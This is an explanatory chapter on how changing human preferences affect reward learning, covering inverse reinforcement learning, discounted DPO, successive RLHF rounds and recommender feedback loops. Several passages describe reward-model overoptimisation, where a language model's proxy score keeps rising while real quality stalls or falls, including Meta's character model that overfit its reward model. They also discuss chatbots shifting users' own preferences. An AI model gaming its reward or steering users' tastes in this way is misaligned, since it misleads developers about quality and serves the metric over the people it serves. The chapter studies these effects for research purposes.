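Observing a learner can even distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan built an environment with four candidate reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically, so watching the expert gave the observer no information about which was the true one. After watching up to 500 attempts by a learner whose choices had fairly little noise, the observer was almost certain of the true reward.

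Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, but the change cancels out only after the learner has tried them all. Suppose every action in some state is worth 5 points more under one candidate reward than under another. A learner who has tried one action compares it with others that she still expects to be worth 0, so the extra 5 points make her more likely to stick with it. An observer can use this to tell the candidates apart only if the learner's initial expectations are known. If those expectations might also have been 5 points higher, her behaviour could fit either candidate.

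The observer doesn't need to know the learning rule exactly. In the grid world, Giles and Chan gave the observer wrong values for a setting that controls how far the learner relies on full results instead of its own running estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, the observer gave the correct reward a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed setting from 0 to 0.8, compared with barely 4 per cent when it assumed a stationary expert. In the same grid, learners were more informative than experts when choices were noisy, but less informative when choices were nearly optimal. All of these learners were simple algorithms.

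*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves how much an observer can infer about preferences from different kinds of learner. It first assumes only that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. Someone who orders the same dish every night meets this condition if she loves it and hates the rest of the menu, but also if she likes everything equally. The observer can learn her best option but, in general, nothing more.

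The observer can recover the whole reward function by counting her choices if she makes them in a Boltzmann-style way, her estimates approach the truth quickly enough, and the noise level is known. She still chooses worse dishes occasionally, and the observer can infer from how often she does so how much worse they are. Her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. The proof requires the true reward to stay fixed while she learns about it. If her tastes were changing too, the counts would mix her old and new preferences.

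### Changed wants or changed beliefs?

Someone who has been choosing A to get apples may switch to B because she has stopped liking apples or because she has learned that A often gives bananas. Preference labels usually don't include what the rater has experienced, so we can't tell from them whether her preferences or her beliefs changed.

Suppose that in 2025 a user thinks the long answer about her kettle is 10 percentage points more likely than the short one to leave it undamaged, and that an undamaged kettle is worth 4 units of reward to her. The expected reward gap between the answers is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so she picks the long one 60 per cent of the time. In 2026 she picks it 69 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8. She may now think the long answer is 20 percentage points more likely to protect the kettle, or she may value an undamaged kettle at 8 units. Her labels can't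 show which changed, because they determine only the product of the probability difference and the value.

A change in patience can also be mistaken for a change in reward. Suppose a quick result is worth 1 point now and a thorough one 1.5 points in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the thorough result is worth 1.16 points now and she prefers it, but with a factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.89 and she prefers the quick one. An observer who still assumes 0.95 would conclude that the thorough result had dropped in value from 1.5 to 1.14, although only her patience had changed.

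Economists face the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe structural econometrics as an attempt to infer a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor from her decision rule. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume a particular relationship between preferences and choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a method misspecified when the real relationship is different.

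*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the aim is to rank all possible policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong noise level but no other error. Even a slight mistake about the discount factor, or about what the person thinks will follow from each action, can lead to a very inaccurate reward. An observer who interprets a person's 2026 choices using their 2025 beliefs makes the second kind of mistake. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the error would be for a typical person.

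A chatbot could have caused any of these changes. It might have taught the user about limescale, made her less patient, or got her used to headings. Finding out whether her wants or her beliefs changed therefore doesn't tell us whether the chatbot induced the drift.

### Data that would separate the causes

Write the gap in reward between the two answers as

$$d_t = a + bt + cE_t$$

where $E_t$ is people's exposure to chatbots, $b$ is exogenous drift per month and $c$ is the effect of one unit of exposure. If everyone's exposure grows by one unit a month, then $E_t = t$ and the gap is $a + (b+c)t$. The labels determine $b + c$ but say nothing about how to divide it. A monthly drift of 0.05 could be entirely exogenous or entirely induced, and a million more labels would only measure the 0.05 more accurately. To separate them, a researcher needs people who give labels on the same date but have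 had different exposure.

The simplest way to separate induced drift from other changes in preference is to compare users with an unexposed group, like the non-users whose preference for the short kettle answer fell by 9 points while users' fell by 19. Attributing the 10-point difference to chatbots assumes that both groups would have changed equally without them, which is more believable if their labels moved in parallel before chatbots arrived. It also assumes that non-users were unexposed. If 3 of their 9 points came from reading chatbot-written text, the induced drift among users would be 13 points.

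Staggered releases make it possible to test whether a model changes tastes without comparing people who chose to use it with people who didn't. If a company launches a model in one country in January and in another in July, the second country serves as the comparison group for six months. If the model changes tastes, the labels should start to shift after January in the first country and after July in the second. A worldwide trend would shift both at once. The comparison can mislead if the company launches first wherever tastes are already changing. After July, there is also no unexposed country left to compare against when looking for slower effects.

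Randomised exposure gives the strongest evidence. A company could randomly assign consenting users to a version that answers in headed lists or one that answers in plain paragraphs. After some months, it could ask everyone to judge the same frozen pairs of answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they used. This design measures the effect of one style relative to the other. Measuring the effect of using a chatbot at all would require a group that doesn't use one, similar to the inactive system that some formal models of changing rewards use for comparison.

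A trial can also help separate wants from beliefs. Before the final judgments, researchers could give a random half of each group the same facts about descaling kettles. If the difference between the groups shrinks among people who received the facts, exposure probably worked partly through beliefs. If it stays the same, a change in taste or habit becomes more likely, though people may also have ignored the facts.

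Even a well-run trial would miss some induced drift. A six-month trial may not show the effects of five years of use. And if chatbots have changed how newspapers, colleagues and textbooks write, that influence reaches both groups equally, so comparing them would not reveal it.

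## Does giving recent data more weight solve the problem?

If preference labels have dates, a developer can give the recent ones more weight. This moves the estimate towards current preferences but makes it noisier, because it relies more heavily on fewer labels. How much the weighting helps depends on how far preferences have moved and how long ago.

### Windows, discounts and step sizes

A *sliding window* keeps the labels from the last few periods and drops the rest. *Exponential discounting* keeps every label but multiplies its weight each period by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. (Earlier formulas used $\gamma$ to discount later rewards instead.) With $\gamma = 0.95$ per week, a 14-week-old label counts about half as much as a new one.

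Suppose the labels in the earlier kettle example, where the gap changed from +2 to −2 after 70 per cent of them, arrived evenly over 100 weeks. With enough labels per week, each method converges to a different gap:

| Method | Fitted gap (current gap: −2) | Equally weighted weeks with similar precision |
|---|---|---|
| All labels equally | 0.63 | 100 |
| Last 50 weeks | −0.31 | 50 |
| Last 30 weeks | −2.00 | 30 |
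| Last 10 weeks | −2.00 | 10 |
| Discount of 0.95 | −0.95 | 39 |
| Discount of 0.90 | −1.72 | 19 |

The 30-week window does best, but only because it starts exactly when preferences changed. The 10-week window is also right on average, but with 20 labels a week its standard error is 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the 30-week window. Shorter windows may also leave out the only comparisons that cover some kinds of response. Discounting gets the sign right at both settings, but it always gives some weight to labels from before the change.

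A system that learns from one label at a time can forget old labels without storing them. Let $o_k$ be 1 if rater $k$ picks the short answer and 0 otherwise, and update the estimated win rate by

$$\hat p_{k+1} = \hat p_k + \mu\,(o_k - \hat p_k)$$

Updating the estimate with a constant step size $\mu$ discounts older labels exponentially, with discount factor $\gamma = 1-\mu$. If the step size for the $k$th label is $1/k$, the estimate is the plain average of all labels so far.

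*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) analyses constant step sizes for an observer who infers a reward function from the noisy learning steps of other agents. The reward jumps at random between several versions. If the step size is comparable to the rate of jumps, the estimate follows the reward from one version to the next. If the step size is much larger, the reward is practically constant while the observer learns it. If it is much smaller, the estimate reflects an average of all the versions, weighted by the share of time each one applies. These results describe the limit of very small steps, so they don't give a step size for a particular dataset.

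When preferences change in phases, it may be better to fit each phase separately, because discounting would gradually reduce the influence of data from a phase that might return. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes methods that split a single recording into segments with different rewards, since a student's goals can shift while solving a problem and a doctor's priorities can shift as a patient's condition changes.

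### A discounted version of DPO

Son and colleagues add exponential discounting to direct preference optimization. Their method, NS-DPO (the NS stands for non-stationary), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,w_i) - h_\theta(x_i,l_i)\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of label $i$ and $T$ is the present, so labels from the latest period, $T-1$, have full weight. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. In the first kettle example, a label that contradicted the estimate had a gradient of 0.69 regardless of its age. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the same label would have a gradient of 0.05 once it was 50 periods old.

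The method doesn't assume any particular pattern of change. To prove a guarantee, Son and colleagues limit only the total amount of change. Let $\theta^*_t$ be the parameters of the best model for people's preferences at time $t$. The *variation budget* $B_T$ is an upper limit on the length of the path that these parameters follow:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|\theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t\|_2 \le B_T$$

One jump of length 3 uses as much of the budget as thirty steps of 0.1 each. If a preference changes and then changes back, both changes count against the budget.

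The proof divides the error in the estimated parameters into two parts. *Learning error* comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and it would exist even if preferences were fixed. *Tracking error* arises because people gave the labels under older preferences. The bound on tracking error is proportional to $B_T/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, so it grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the method remembers more. Forgetting faster has its own cost, since old labels then contribute less information. In the bound on lost reward, this appears as a factor of about $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}$ that multiplies both errors. Son and colleagues recommend

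$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. With this choice, they bound the *regret*, which is the expected reward lost at time $T$ compared with the best model. The bound is of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For fixed rewards, standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels under drift, compared with 4 times as many when preferences are fixed.

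This guarantee covers only models that are linear in a fixed set of features, and the developer has to know $B_T$ in advance. The analysis also assumes that $n$ grows in proportion to the number of periods. If preferences drift at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion too, and the bound gets worse as data accumulates. The bound also can't hold for every path within the budget. If all of the change happens after the last label, the data don't reflect it, and more old labels can't make the regret shrink. The proof in effect spreads the change over all the periods, so the guarantee is more believable for gradual drift than for a recent jump.

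Son and colleagues' synthetic task gives a sense of the numbers. It has eight parameters and 100 periods, with 20 labels in each. Preferences stay fixed for 33 periods, change gradually for the next 33, and then stay fixed again. The parameters form a vector of length 2 that turns through a right angle, so the path is $2 \times \pi/2 \approx 3.14$ long. The recommended discount is

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{3.14}{8 \times 100}} \approx 0.94$$

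All the labels together then carry as much weight as about 16 periods of new labels. About 89 per cent of that weight falls on labels from after the change, compared with 34 per cent under ordinary DPO.

The exact discount made little difference in the simulations. NS-DPO picked the preferred response in more than 80 per cent of test pairs for any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, though this measure doesn't show whether the model correctly estimated how much better each preferred response was. Sliding windows were more sensitive to the choice of length. A window of 33 periods worked well because preferences were fixed throughout it, while longer windows included conflicting labels. A window of 10 reached similar accuracy but took more training steps.

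### Tests on language models

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, on preference datasets with simulated drift. In one dataset, the preference labels came from an existing reward model, PairRM, up to a certain date and from another, ArmoRM, afterwards. In a second dataset, the labels were based first on a helpfulness score and later on a safety score.

In these tests NS-DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. The gap was largest when most of the labels had flipped and the change came late. We would expect this from the weights. If the change comes at period 81 of 100, only 20 per cent of the labels reflect the new preferences, but a discount of 0.95 gives them 65 per cent of the weight.

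For the switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers used the known date of the change to set the discount. Their formula gives a discount of about 0.77 for a change at period 80. A developer would first have to estimate that date and might get it wrong.

NS-DPO also did better when preferences changed gradually. The researchers took survey answers from the United States and shifted them step by step towards those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached accuracies above 60 per cent on the final preferences, compared with around 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped, possibly because the test date was later than any in the training data, so the model had to extrapolate.

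NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, so Son and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use it when they don't know whether preferences have changed. That may be too optimistic for small datasets. A discount of 0.95 over 100 periods leaves 10,000 comparisons with about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones. That was evidently enough in these experiments, but the labels came from reward models, which are more consistent than people. With a few hundred labels from human raters, the extra noise from discounting could matter more than a small drift.

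The researchers constructed all of this drift, so they knew why the labels had changed, which a developer with real data usually doesn't. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) used data with real dates to study a related problem, predicting a model's next score. They tested 19 open models on 12 datasets, including patents, news questions and medical abstracts. Using only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third, compared with averaging all earlier years. For monthly scores, the improvement was about a fifth.

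Older data were still useful. Every monthly forecasting method that modelled the history of the scores predicted better than the latest month alone, including simple exponential smoothing, the constant-step rule described above. This favours gradually discounting older data rather than using only a very short window. But Thomas and colleagues were predicting how well models perform tasks, and people's preferences may change at a different pace.

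A forecaster can also try to predict where preferences are heading. *MEMOIR* (2026), which tests a recommender system on Amazon reviews, assumes that each user's tastes drift in a consistent direction. The paper suggests, but does not test, that this assumption may be useless or harmful for users whose tastes go back and forth.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Someone who comes to prefer longer answers probably still wants them to be accurate. Sliding windows and discounting reduce the influence of old data about both preferences at the same rate. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose reducing it only where predictions have gone wrong. Their system picks one of several responses for a user and receives a rating for that response only. It tracks its uncertainty about each direction in a 128-dimensional feature space and tries uncertain options more often.

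Each new rating normally reduces this uncertainty. If the prediction error is larger than the user's recent average, PEARL adds some uncertainty back, but only in the direction of the response whose rating it mispredicted. If preferences shift in $s$ of $d$ directions, forgetting uniformly adds about $d/s$ times as much total uncertainty as forgetting only in those $s$ directions, for the same effect there. With 128 directions and a shift in about 5, that is roughly 25 times as much. This assumes similar uncertainty in every direction, and the 5 is a rough estimate.

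The main test used PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier, with all of some users' ratings inverted so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. When half the users' ratings were inverted, PEARL averaged 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.616 for PEARL without selective forgetting, 0.560 for the best sliding-window method and 0.542 for random choice. A discounted method averaged about 0.06 less than PEARL when its discount was 0.99, and about the same as PEARL without selective forgetting when its discount was 0.999. When preferences were stable, PEARL averaged 0.681, almost the same as the 0.684 for a system that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating.

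This is good evidence for adapting to some users faster than others, but weaker evidence for forgetting some qualities faster than others, because inverting all of a person's ratings reverses all her preferences at once. All the online systems retrained their reward networks on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, so PEARL's selective forgetting affected which responses it tried, not how much weight each rating had in training. A developer with a finished set of comparisons can't try new responses, so would need a different version of the method. The trigger is also imprecise. It fired in about 40 per cent of interactions, and either a careless rating or a changed preference can set it off.

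### Is the newest preference the right one?

These methods all aim to recover current preferences, which Son and colleagues explicitly treat as the most important. A developer usually wants this if people's tastes changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if the model caused the change, giving recent labels more weight makes the next model learn the influenced preferences sooner.

Suppose a chatbot has collected 100 weeks of labels favouring plain paragraphs. Its users then come to prefer headed lists just as strongly, because the chatbot writes that way. If the developer weights all the labels equally, the reward estimate will favour plain paragraphs for another 100 weeks. With a weekly discount of 0.95, it will favour headed lists after 14 weeks. Selective forgetting could speed this up further, since the reward model's predictions would be worst for the tastes that the chatbot had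 changed.

If the new preference lasts, it will eventually dominate the estimate at any discount rate, and even in a pooled dataset. Discounting older data more slowly would only delay this, so a developer can't use the discount rate to filter out the model's influence.

Old labels aren't inherently more accurate than recent ones, though. In the earlier example, the share preferring the short kettle answer fell from 69 to 50 per cent among chatbot users, but only to 60 per cent among comparable non-users. If the non-users show what would have happened without chatbots, the reward gap would now be 0.41 instead of 0. Pooling equal numbers of users' labels from 2024 and 2026 gives a gap of 0.38, which is very close, but only by coincidence. If the non-users' share had also fallen to 50 per cent, chatbots would have induced none of the drift and the right gap would be 0, but the pooled estimate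 would still be 0.38.

Earlier influences had shaped the older labels too. People in 2024 had already used earlier chatbots, and advertising, schools and search engines had affected what they expected from an answer. As Keswani and colleagues argue, which preference an AI system should follow depends on why the preference changed, and we can't tell that from the date of a label.

A developer who wants to limit the model's influence would have to weight labels by what caused them instead of by age. For example, the developer could record how much each rater has used the chatbot and give more weight to current labels from people who have used it little. But those people may not want the same things as regular users, so the developer would also be deciding whose preferences the model should serve.

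## What happens to labels across successive rounds of RLHF?

In RLHF, developers work in *rounds*. They collect comparisons, fit a reward model, train a new language model against it, and then collect comparisons of the new model's responses. Old and new labels therefore usually concern different responses, but weighting labels by age treats them as evidence about the same thing. By the fourth round, the oldest labels describe text that the current model may no longer write, and the people judging may have different tastes or instructions.

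### Why one round isn't enough

A reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and training the language model makes its responses less like those. Suppose the reward model was trained on comparisons between kettle answers of 50 to 300 words, in which the longer answer usually won. It may then give its highest score to a 2,000-word answer, although no labeller has judged one that long. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when a language model's score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls.

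In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. Both halves came from the same dataset, so changing preferences can't explain the gap.

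Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate at comparing two high-scoring responses, partly because the data contained few such pairs. The researchers therefore used their best current model to collect new comparisons, added these to the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new language models, then repeated the cycle.

### Anthropic and Llama 2

Anthropic's team updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks. This produced 22,000 new comparisons for helpfulness, which the team added to 44,000 from the original model and 52,000 from an intermediate stage. In the intermediate stage, the system usually generated 16 candidates for each response and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest. The team gave every comparison equal weight, regardless of when it was collected.

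To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained models on two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the original model, and the other took a third from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that labelling new responses helps, at least over a period of weeks.

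It is less clear whether the raters stayed the same. The final reward model predicted 74 per cent of labels from the first stage, 70 per cent from the second and 67 per cent from the weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better responses, which are harder to tell apart. But they also say their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved in quality. At one point, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80 per cent of the data, so a few people joining or leaving could have shifted the labels.

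Crowdworkers distinguished less sharply between similar models than in an earlier experiment. The main suspected cause was a change in how the models sampled their text. Another possible cause was a change in workers' expectations, since they had mostly been talking to better models before the test.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger version of the same process, with 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and five successive chat models. Meta gathered new labels on the latest model before each round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar responses. The responses also got longer, from an average of 159 tokens (word pieces) in the first batch to 259 in the last. New annotators joined, existing ones became more practised, and Meta asked annotators to write progressively harder prompts.

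Pairs of nearly equal responses also became more common as the models improved. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 81 per cent of test pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 55 per cent of pairs where they rated one negligibly better or were unsure. A growing share of near-ties therefore lowers the reward model's accuracy even if raters' preferences don't change.

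Meta kept the labels from earlier batches. The first seven batches contain 20 per cent of the comparisons and the last four contain 55 per cent, so a model fitted to all the batches together is weighted towards recent weeks even if older labels are not discounted. Meta also kept public datasets of judgments on other developers' models because it had seen no harm from them.

Discarding older material caused a problem in another part of the process. Up to the third chat model, Meta trained each version only on the best-scoring responses from the version before. The third model was worse at writing rhymes. Meta reports that bringing back top responses from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures. These were responses chosen by a reward model, not preference labels, so the episode concerns forgotten skills and doesn't show whether old judgments remain valid.

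### Rounds since 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which Meta trained each reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization.

The fullest recent account of reusing labels also comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. At each update they trained a reward model on all the labels so far, then tested it on earlier and later batches. For labels on stored conversations, the percentages of correct predictions were:

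| Reward model includes labels up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model predicted the following month's labels only slightly better than chance, with 50.3 per cent accuracy on conversations that annotators held live with the language model. The December reward model did as well on the newest batch as on the oldest, so the later pairs were not simply harder to judge. Either the prompts and responses had changed in ways the earlier reward models couldn't handle, or the annotators were judging by different criteria.

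Nie and colleagues favour the explanation that the data changed. They note that adding new batches hardly hurt accuracy on old ones, and credit this to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible. But the questions for annotators changed with new features and newly discovered failures, and the team adjusted the guidelines and the mix of data after the twelfth version used far too many emojis. An emoji-filled reply might then win under the old guidelines and lose under the new ones, although the team also filtered out some pairs with large differences in emoji count.

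Changes in annotation tools can matter as much as changes in guidelines. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three ways of collecting human judgments to improve a reward model. The reward model gained 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on the qualities to look for, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and leading language models. A developer who improves the tools between rounds gets better labels, but can no longer attribute a difference between rounds to the raters' preferences.

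Other tools can hide a change in preferences. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using the latest reward models to give human annotators an initial ranking of responses as guidance, and reports that this made evaluations more consistent and objective. But if annotators' tastes have changed since the last round, the suggested ranking still reflects the old tastes, and annotators who rely on it will produce labels that change less than their preferences do.

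### Date and model version change together

Because each round covers new responses, a developer can't easily tell whether the responses or the raters have changed. Suppose raters in round 1 like length, and compare a long answer A with a medium answer B. The model then learns to write differently, and in round 2 the comparison is between B and a short answer C. By now raters like brevity. Each step in length is worth 1 point, first in one direction and then in the other:

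| Answer | Reward in round 1 | Reward in round 2 | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (long) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B (medium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (short) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Raters choose A over B 73 per cent of the time in round 1, and C over B 73 per cent of the time in round 2. The joint fit reproduces both rates exactly by putting A and C each 1 point above B. It therefore predicts an even split between A and C, but current raters would choose C with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88 per cent of the time.

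The error can't be detected from the labels, because people with a fixed dislike of medium-length answers would have given exactly the same ones. Giving older labels less weight doesn't help if the reward model can score each answer separately, because there are no newer labels on A to outweigh the old ones. If the reward model could score answers only by length, the labels from different rounds would conflict. With equal numbers of labels, it would give all three answers the same reward and still predict an even split between A and C.

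The same caution applies to the *CharacterFlywheel* results. If each batch contains a different style of response, a reward model can learn a separate rule for each style and fit old and new batches equally well, even if annotators' preferences have changed.

The error can carry over into the finished model. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. If the starting model writes A three times as often as C, the trained model will too. Bai and colleagues began each round of training from an early model rather than the latest one. This practice can bring back the early model's habits wherever the only labels on them are old.

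Meta's procedure partly links the rounds. After training a new version, Meta sampled responses from both that version and the previous one for the next batch of labels, which showed whether the new version was better. But if raters compare version 1 with version 2 in one round and version 2 with version 3 in the next, the comparisons form the same chain as A, B and C, and including version 2 in both rounds doesn't reveal that the raters changed.

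An anchor pair repeated in both rounds would reveal the change, because the share choosing A over B would fall from 73 to 27 per cent. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 15 independent labels in each round would be enough to detect this shift. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers several model snapshots at once, including some from different rounds, and used comparisons between them to track the models' progress. If two snapshots stayed available for several weeks, their head-to-head results could also serve as a rough check on the raters, though each snapshot would be answering new prompts.

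### A four-round experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how to combine the data from different rounds. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters for four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 instructions. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, called a *gold reward*, supplied the labels in place of people. The reward models fitted to its labels were much smaller, with 70 or 160 million parameters, so they could make mistakes that would show up in comparison with the gold reward.

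The researchers compared three ways of using the labels: keeping only the latest round, pooling every round, and sampling from all rounds to get a set no larger than a single round. Pooling worked best. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once training moved the language model far from its starting point (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at that distance with all three methods.

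The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to have come from having up to four times as many labels, and little from mixing old and new responses. Wolf and colleagues also point to dataset size. Improvements shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever method they used.

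Further rounds don't always end overoptimisation in practice either. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7 per cent when scored by one trained on internal traffic. In a live test, a measure of active users' engagement was 2.9 per cent lower. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the character model to the first reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65 per cent.

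Wolf and colleagues' result does not establish that developers should keep all their old human labels, because the gold reward in the experiment never changed. A label from the first round was still as good a guide to the gold reward in the fourth round, even if it concerned outdated responses. Under those conditions, the main drawback of pooling labels is extra computation.

A simple calculation shows how drift could change the result. Suppose a developer estimates one reward gap near zero from 1,000 labels in each of four rounds. Using only the last round gives a standard error of 0.063, while pooling all four halves it to 0.032. If the gap grows by $\delta$ per round, the pooled estimate lags behind the current gap by about $1.5\delta$, the average of lags of 3, 2, 1 and 0 rounds. Pooling has the smaller mean squared error only if

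$$0.032^2 + (1.5\,\delta)^2 < 0.063^2$$

which means that $\delta$ must be below about 0.036. That corresponds to a change in the win rate of less than one percentage point per round. A real reward model has to learn far more than one gap from its labels, so it may benefit from old data even when preferences drift faster. But the calculation shows that the answer depends on the speed of drift, which was zero in this experiment.

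A better test would change the gold reward between rounds. Son and colleagues made a similar switch, but they trained on finished datasets instead of collecting new responses from each successive model. Combining the two designs would show how much drift it takes before pooling labels from all rounds does worse than using only the latest round. The researchers would be choosing the speed of drift, so developers would still need to measure it in their own raters.

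### Changed responses and changed judges

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" and "distribution shift" as separate problems. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that change over time, and further rounds of data collection for unusual responses produced by a newly trained model.

New rounds of RLHF supply judgments on responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. These judgments don't have to come from people. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the language model and updating the reward model, so that the reward model keeps up with the changing responses. Some of the training labels are derived from the original reward model. Those labels can help the reward model handle new text, but they contain no new evidence about what people want.

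When people do the labelling, each round's labels also reflect changes in the labellers, whether they have new tastes or have misread a new instruction. The reward model's accuracy on the latest batch can rise in either case, because accuracy measures how well the model predicts those labels.

Later rounds may not correct a mistaken change in how raters label answers. Suppose a faulty instruction in round 2 makes raters prefer short answers to medium ones, and the developer corrects it before round 3. The model now writes short answers, so raters in round 3 compare short answers with very short ones. The only labels comparing medium with short answers still come from the faulty round. Pooling the rounds keeps those labels, but using only the latest round discards all evidence about medium answers.

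Repeating some old pairs as anchors in every new batch would remedy this. In the *CharacterFlywheel* case, annotators could have judged a few hundred of September's pairs again in December. If agreement between the old and new labels had been close to the level within September, the September reward model probably did so badly on December's labels because the responses or prompts were new. Much lower agreement would have suggested that the judging had changed, and the September labels would have needed replacing even though the December reward model could still predict 74 per cent of them.

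## What did recommender systems show about feedback loops?

A recommender system chooses which films, videos or products to show each user, usually by predicting what that user will click or watch. Like a language model in repeated rounds of RLHF, it determines what people can react to, and engineers then train the next version on those reactions. Companies have run recommenders this way for about two decades, so researchers have had time to develop theories of this feedback loop and run experiments on millions of users.

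### Missing clicks are not dislikes

People can give signals only about items that the system has recommended, a problem that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call *exposure bias* in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. If a user has never clicked on a horror film, she may dislike horror, or the system may never have shown her any. If engineers count every missing click as a dislike, the system will offer her less horror and collect less of the evidence that could correct a mistake.

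Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with a method from causal inference. The *propensity* of a rating is the probability that it ends up in the data. *Inverse-propensity weighting* divides each recorded rating by its propensity, so that unlikely ratings count for more:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{recorded}} \frac{Y_i}{P_i}$$

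Here $N$ is the number of ratings there would be if everyone rated everything, $Y_i$ is a rating, and $P_i$ is its propensity. To measure a recommender's accuracy instead, engineers replace $Y_i$ with its prediction error.

Suppose 100 horror lovers would give a certain film 5 stars and 100 romance lovers would give it 1, so the true average is 3. The system shows the film to half of the horror lovers and a tenth of the romance lovers, and everyone who sees it rates it. The data then contain 50 fives and 10 ones, with an average of 4.33. With weighting, each five counts twice and each one counts ten times:

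$$\hat R = \frac{50 \times 5 \times 2 + 10 \times 1 \times 10}{200} = \frac{600}{200} = 3$$

This works because a rating with a propensity of 0.1 appears a tenth of the time and counts ten times when it does. The disadvantage is that small propensities make the estimate noisy. With a propensity of 0.01, one rating counts a hundred times, so the estimate can change a lot depending on whether that rating appears. The method can't be used when a propensity is zero, because no weight can replace ratings that the system never collects.

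Engineers know the propensities when the system chooses at random what to show, but have to estimate them when users choose for themselves. Schnabel and colleagues estimated them for song ratings from Yahoo and tested their predictions on users' ratings of randomly chosen songs. Inverse-propensity weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

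The method corrects for which ratings get recorded, but it assumes that the ratings are fixed. It assigns one $Y_i$ to each person and film, with no date and no record of what the person watched before. If a romance lover comes to enjoy horror after the system has shown her twenty horror films, her new rating is a result of those recommendations. Weighting can't recover the rating she would have given without them.

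### When showing an item changes the taste for it

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, drop the assumption of fixed tastes. In their simulation, a user has an interest $u_t(a)$ in each item $a$ at time $t$, and clicks on the item with probability $\sigma(u_t(a))$ when the system shows it. Her interest then changes by a fixed step $\delta_a$:

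$$u_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} u_t(a) + \delta_a & \text{if she clicks} \\ u_t(a) - \delta_a & \text{if she doesn't} \end{cases}$$

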